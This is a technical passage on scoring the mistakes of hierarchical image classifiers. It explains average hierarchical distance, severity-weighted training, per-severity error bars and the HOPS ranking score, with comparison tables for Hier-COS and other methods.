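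If classifiers make different numbers of errors, it is better to average severity over all images, counting each correct answer as zero. With LCA height as the severity, this average is called the average hierarchical distance, and it equals the error rate multiplied by the mean mistake severity. For 100 images, the ten errors of severity 3 give 0.30, and the ten extra errors raise this to 0.40. Lower is better, and on iNaturalist-19 the ordinary classifier scores 0.65 and Barz and Denzler's scores 1.24.

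We can use this average to check whether the milder errors Olmo and colleagues obtained made up for the lost accuracy. In the table below, severity is 4 minus the average human rating, so a "Highly Reasonable" error has a severity of zero.

| Trained with | Average severity of rated errors | Severity per image, CIFAR-10+ | Severity per image, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 3.26 | 1.67 | 0.27 |
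| Direct ratings | 2.28 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| WordNet | 2.26 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Human confusions | 2.20 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

All three weighted losses do better than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10+, where every classifier makes many errors, but only the loss weighted by direct ratings does better on CIFAR-10. The calculation is rough, because people rated only errors on CIFAR-10+, and Olmo and colleagues had selected errors far from the true class. Still, it suggests that a builder with an accurate classifier should be wary of a training method that makes the average error milder but adds many errors.

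Sani and Anand repeat the objection that the average over all images depends too much on accuracy. For example, a classifier that makes ten errors of severity 9 has a total severity of 90, while one that makes 95 errors of severity 1 has a total of 95. The first gets the better score even though all its errors are egregious. Whether this is the right result depends on whether one error of severity 9 is as bad as nine of severity 1.

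Reporting the number of errors at each level of severity avoids this problem. *HemaHier* (Bozorgpour et al., 2026) does this for classifiers of bone-marrow cells. It shows each classifier's error rate as a bar divided by clinical severity, from confusing neighbouring stages of maturity to assigning a cell to the wrong lineage. Readers can see whether the severe part of the bar has shrunk or the mild part has grown.

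### Scoring the whole order with HOPS

None of these averages measures how sensibly a classifier orders its other guesses. Averaging the distance over the top five guesses gives the same result whatever their order. Sani and Anand therefore designed the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score (HOPS), mentioned in the previous section.

Here is how it works for a picture of a beagle with four classes. The hierarchy gives beagle a rank of 0, poodle 1, cat 2 and truck 3, so the ideal list of ranks is 0, 1, 2, 3. The steps are:

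1. Sort the classes by the classifier's probabilities and write down their ranks in that order.
2. Find the difference from the ideal rank at each position.
3. Multiply the differences by weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ and add them up. In larger trees several classes can share a rank, and the weights then fall gradually within each rank.
4. Divide by the total for the worst possible order, which is 4.125 here, and subtract the result from 1.

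| Classifier's order | Ranks | HOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle, poodle, cat, truck | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| Beagle, truck, cat, poodle | 0, 3, 2, 1 | 0.70 |
| Poodle, beagle, cat, truck | 1, 0, 2, 3 | 0.64 |
| Truck, beagle, poodle, cat | 3, 0, 1, 2 | 0.06 |

HOPS needs only the order of the errors within each row of the severity matrix, so people's ratings don't have to form a proper scale. But its weights are a choice, and some of the resulting scores are debatable. The correct label followed by the others in a bad order gets 0.70, barely more than the 0.64 for calling the beagle a poodle. Someone who sees only the first label would consider that difference much larger.

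Sani and Anand used HOPS to test their training method, Hier-COS. Hier-COS gives every category in the tree its own dimension in the classifier's final features, and each class also shares the dimensions of the categories above it. Classes with more common ancestors therefore share more dimensions. The table compares an ordinary classifier (the first figure in each cell) with Hier-COS.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean mistake severity | Average over all images | HOPS |
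|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 79.6%, 81.8% | 2.09, 2.09 | 0.43, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8%, 77.8% | 2.33, 2.21 | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.54, 0.93 |
| iNaturalist-19 | 70.9%, 71.2% | 2.23, 2.06 | 0.65, 0.59 | 0.46, 0.96 |
| tieredImageNet-H | 73.6%, 72.2% | 6.95, 6.70 | 1.83, 1.86 | 0.58, 0.94 |

HOPS rises sharply on all four datasets, but the severity of the label the classifier returns changes much less. On tieredImageNet-H, average severity over all images is slightly worse because accuracy fell. Hier-COS is therefore most useful for products that show several suggestions. For a product that shows one label, average severity over all images and the number of egregious errors are more informative than HOPS.
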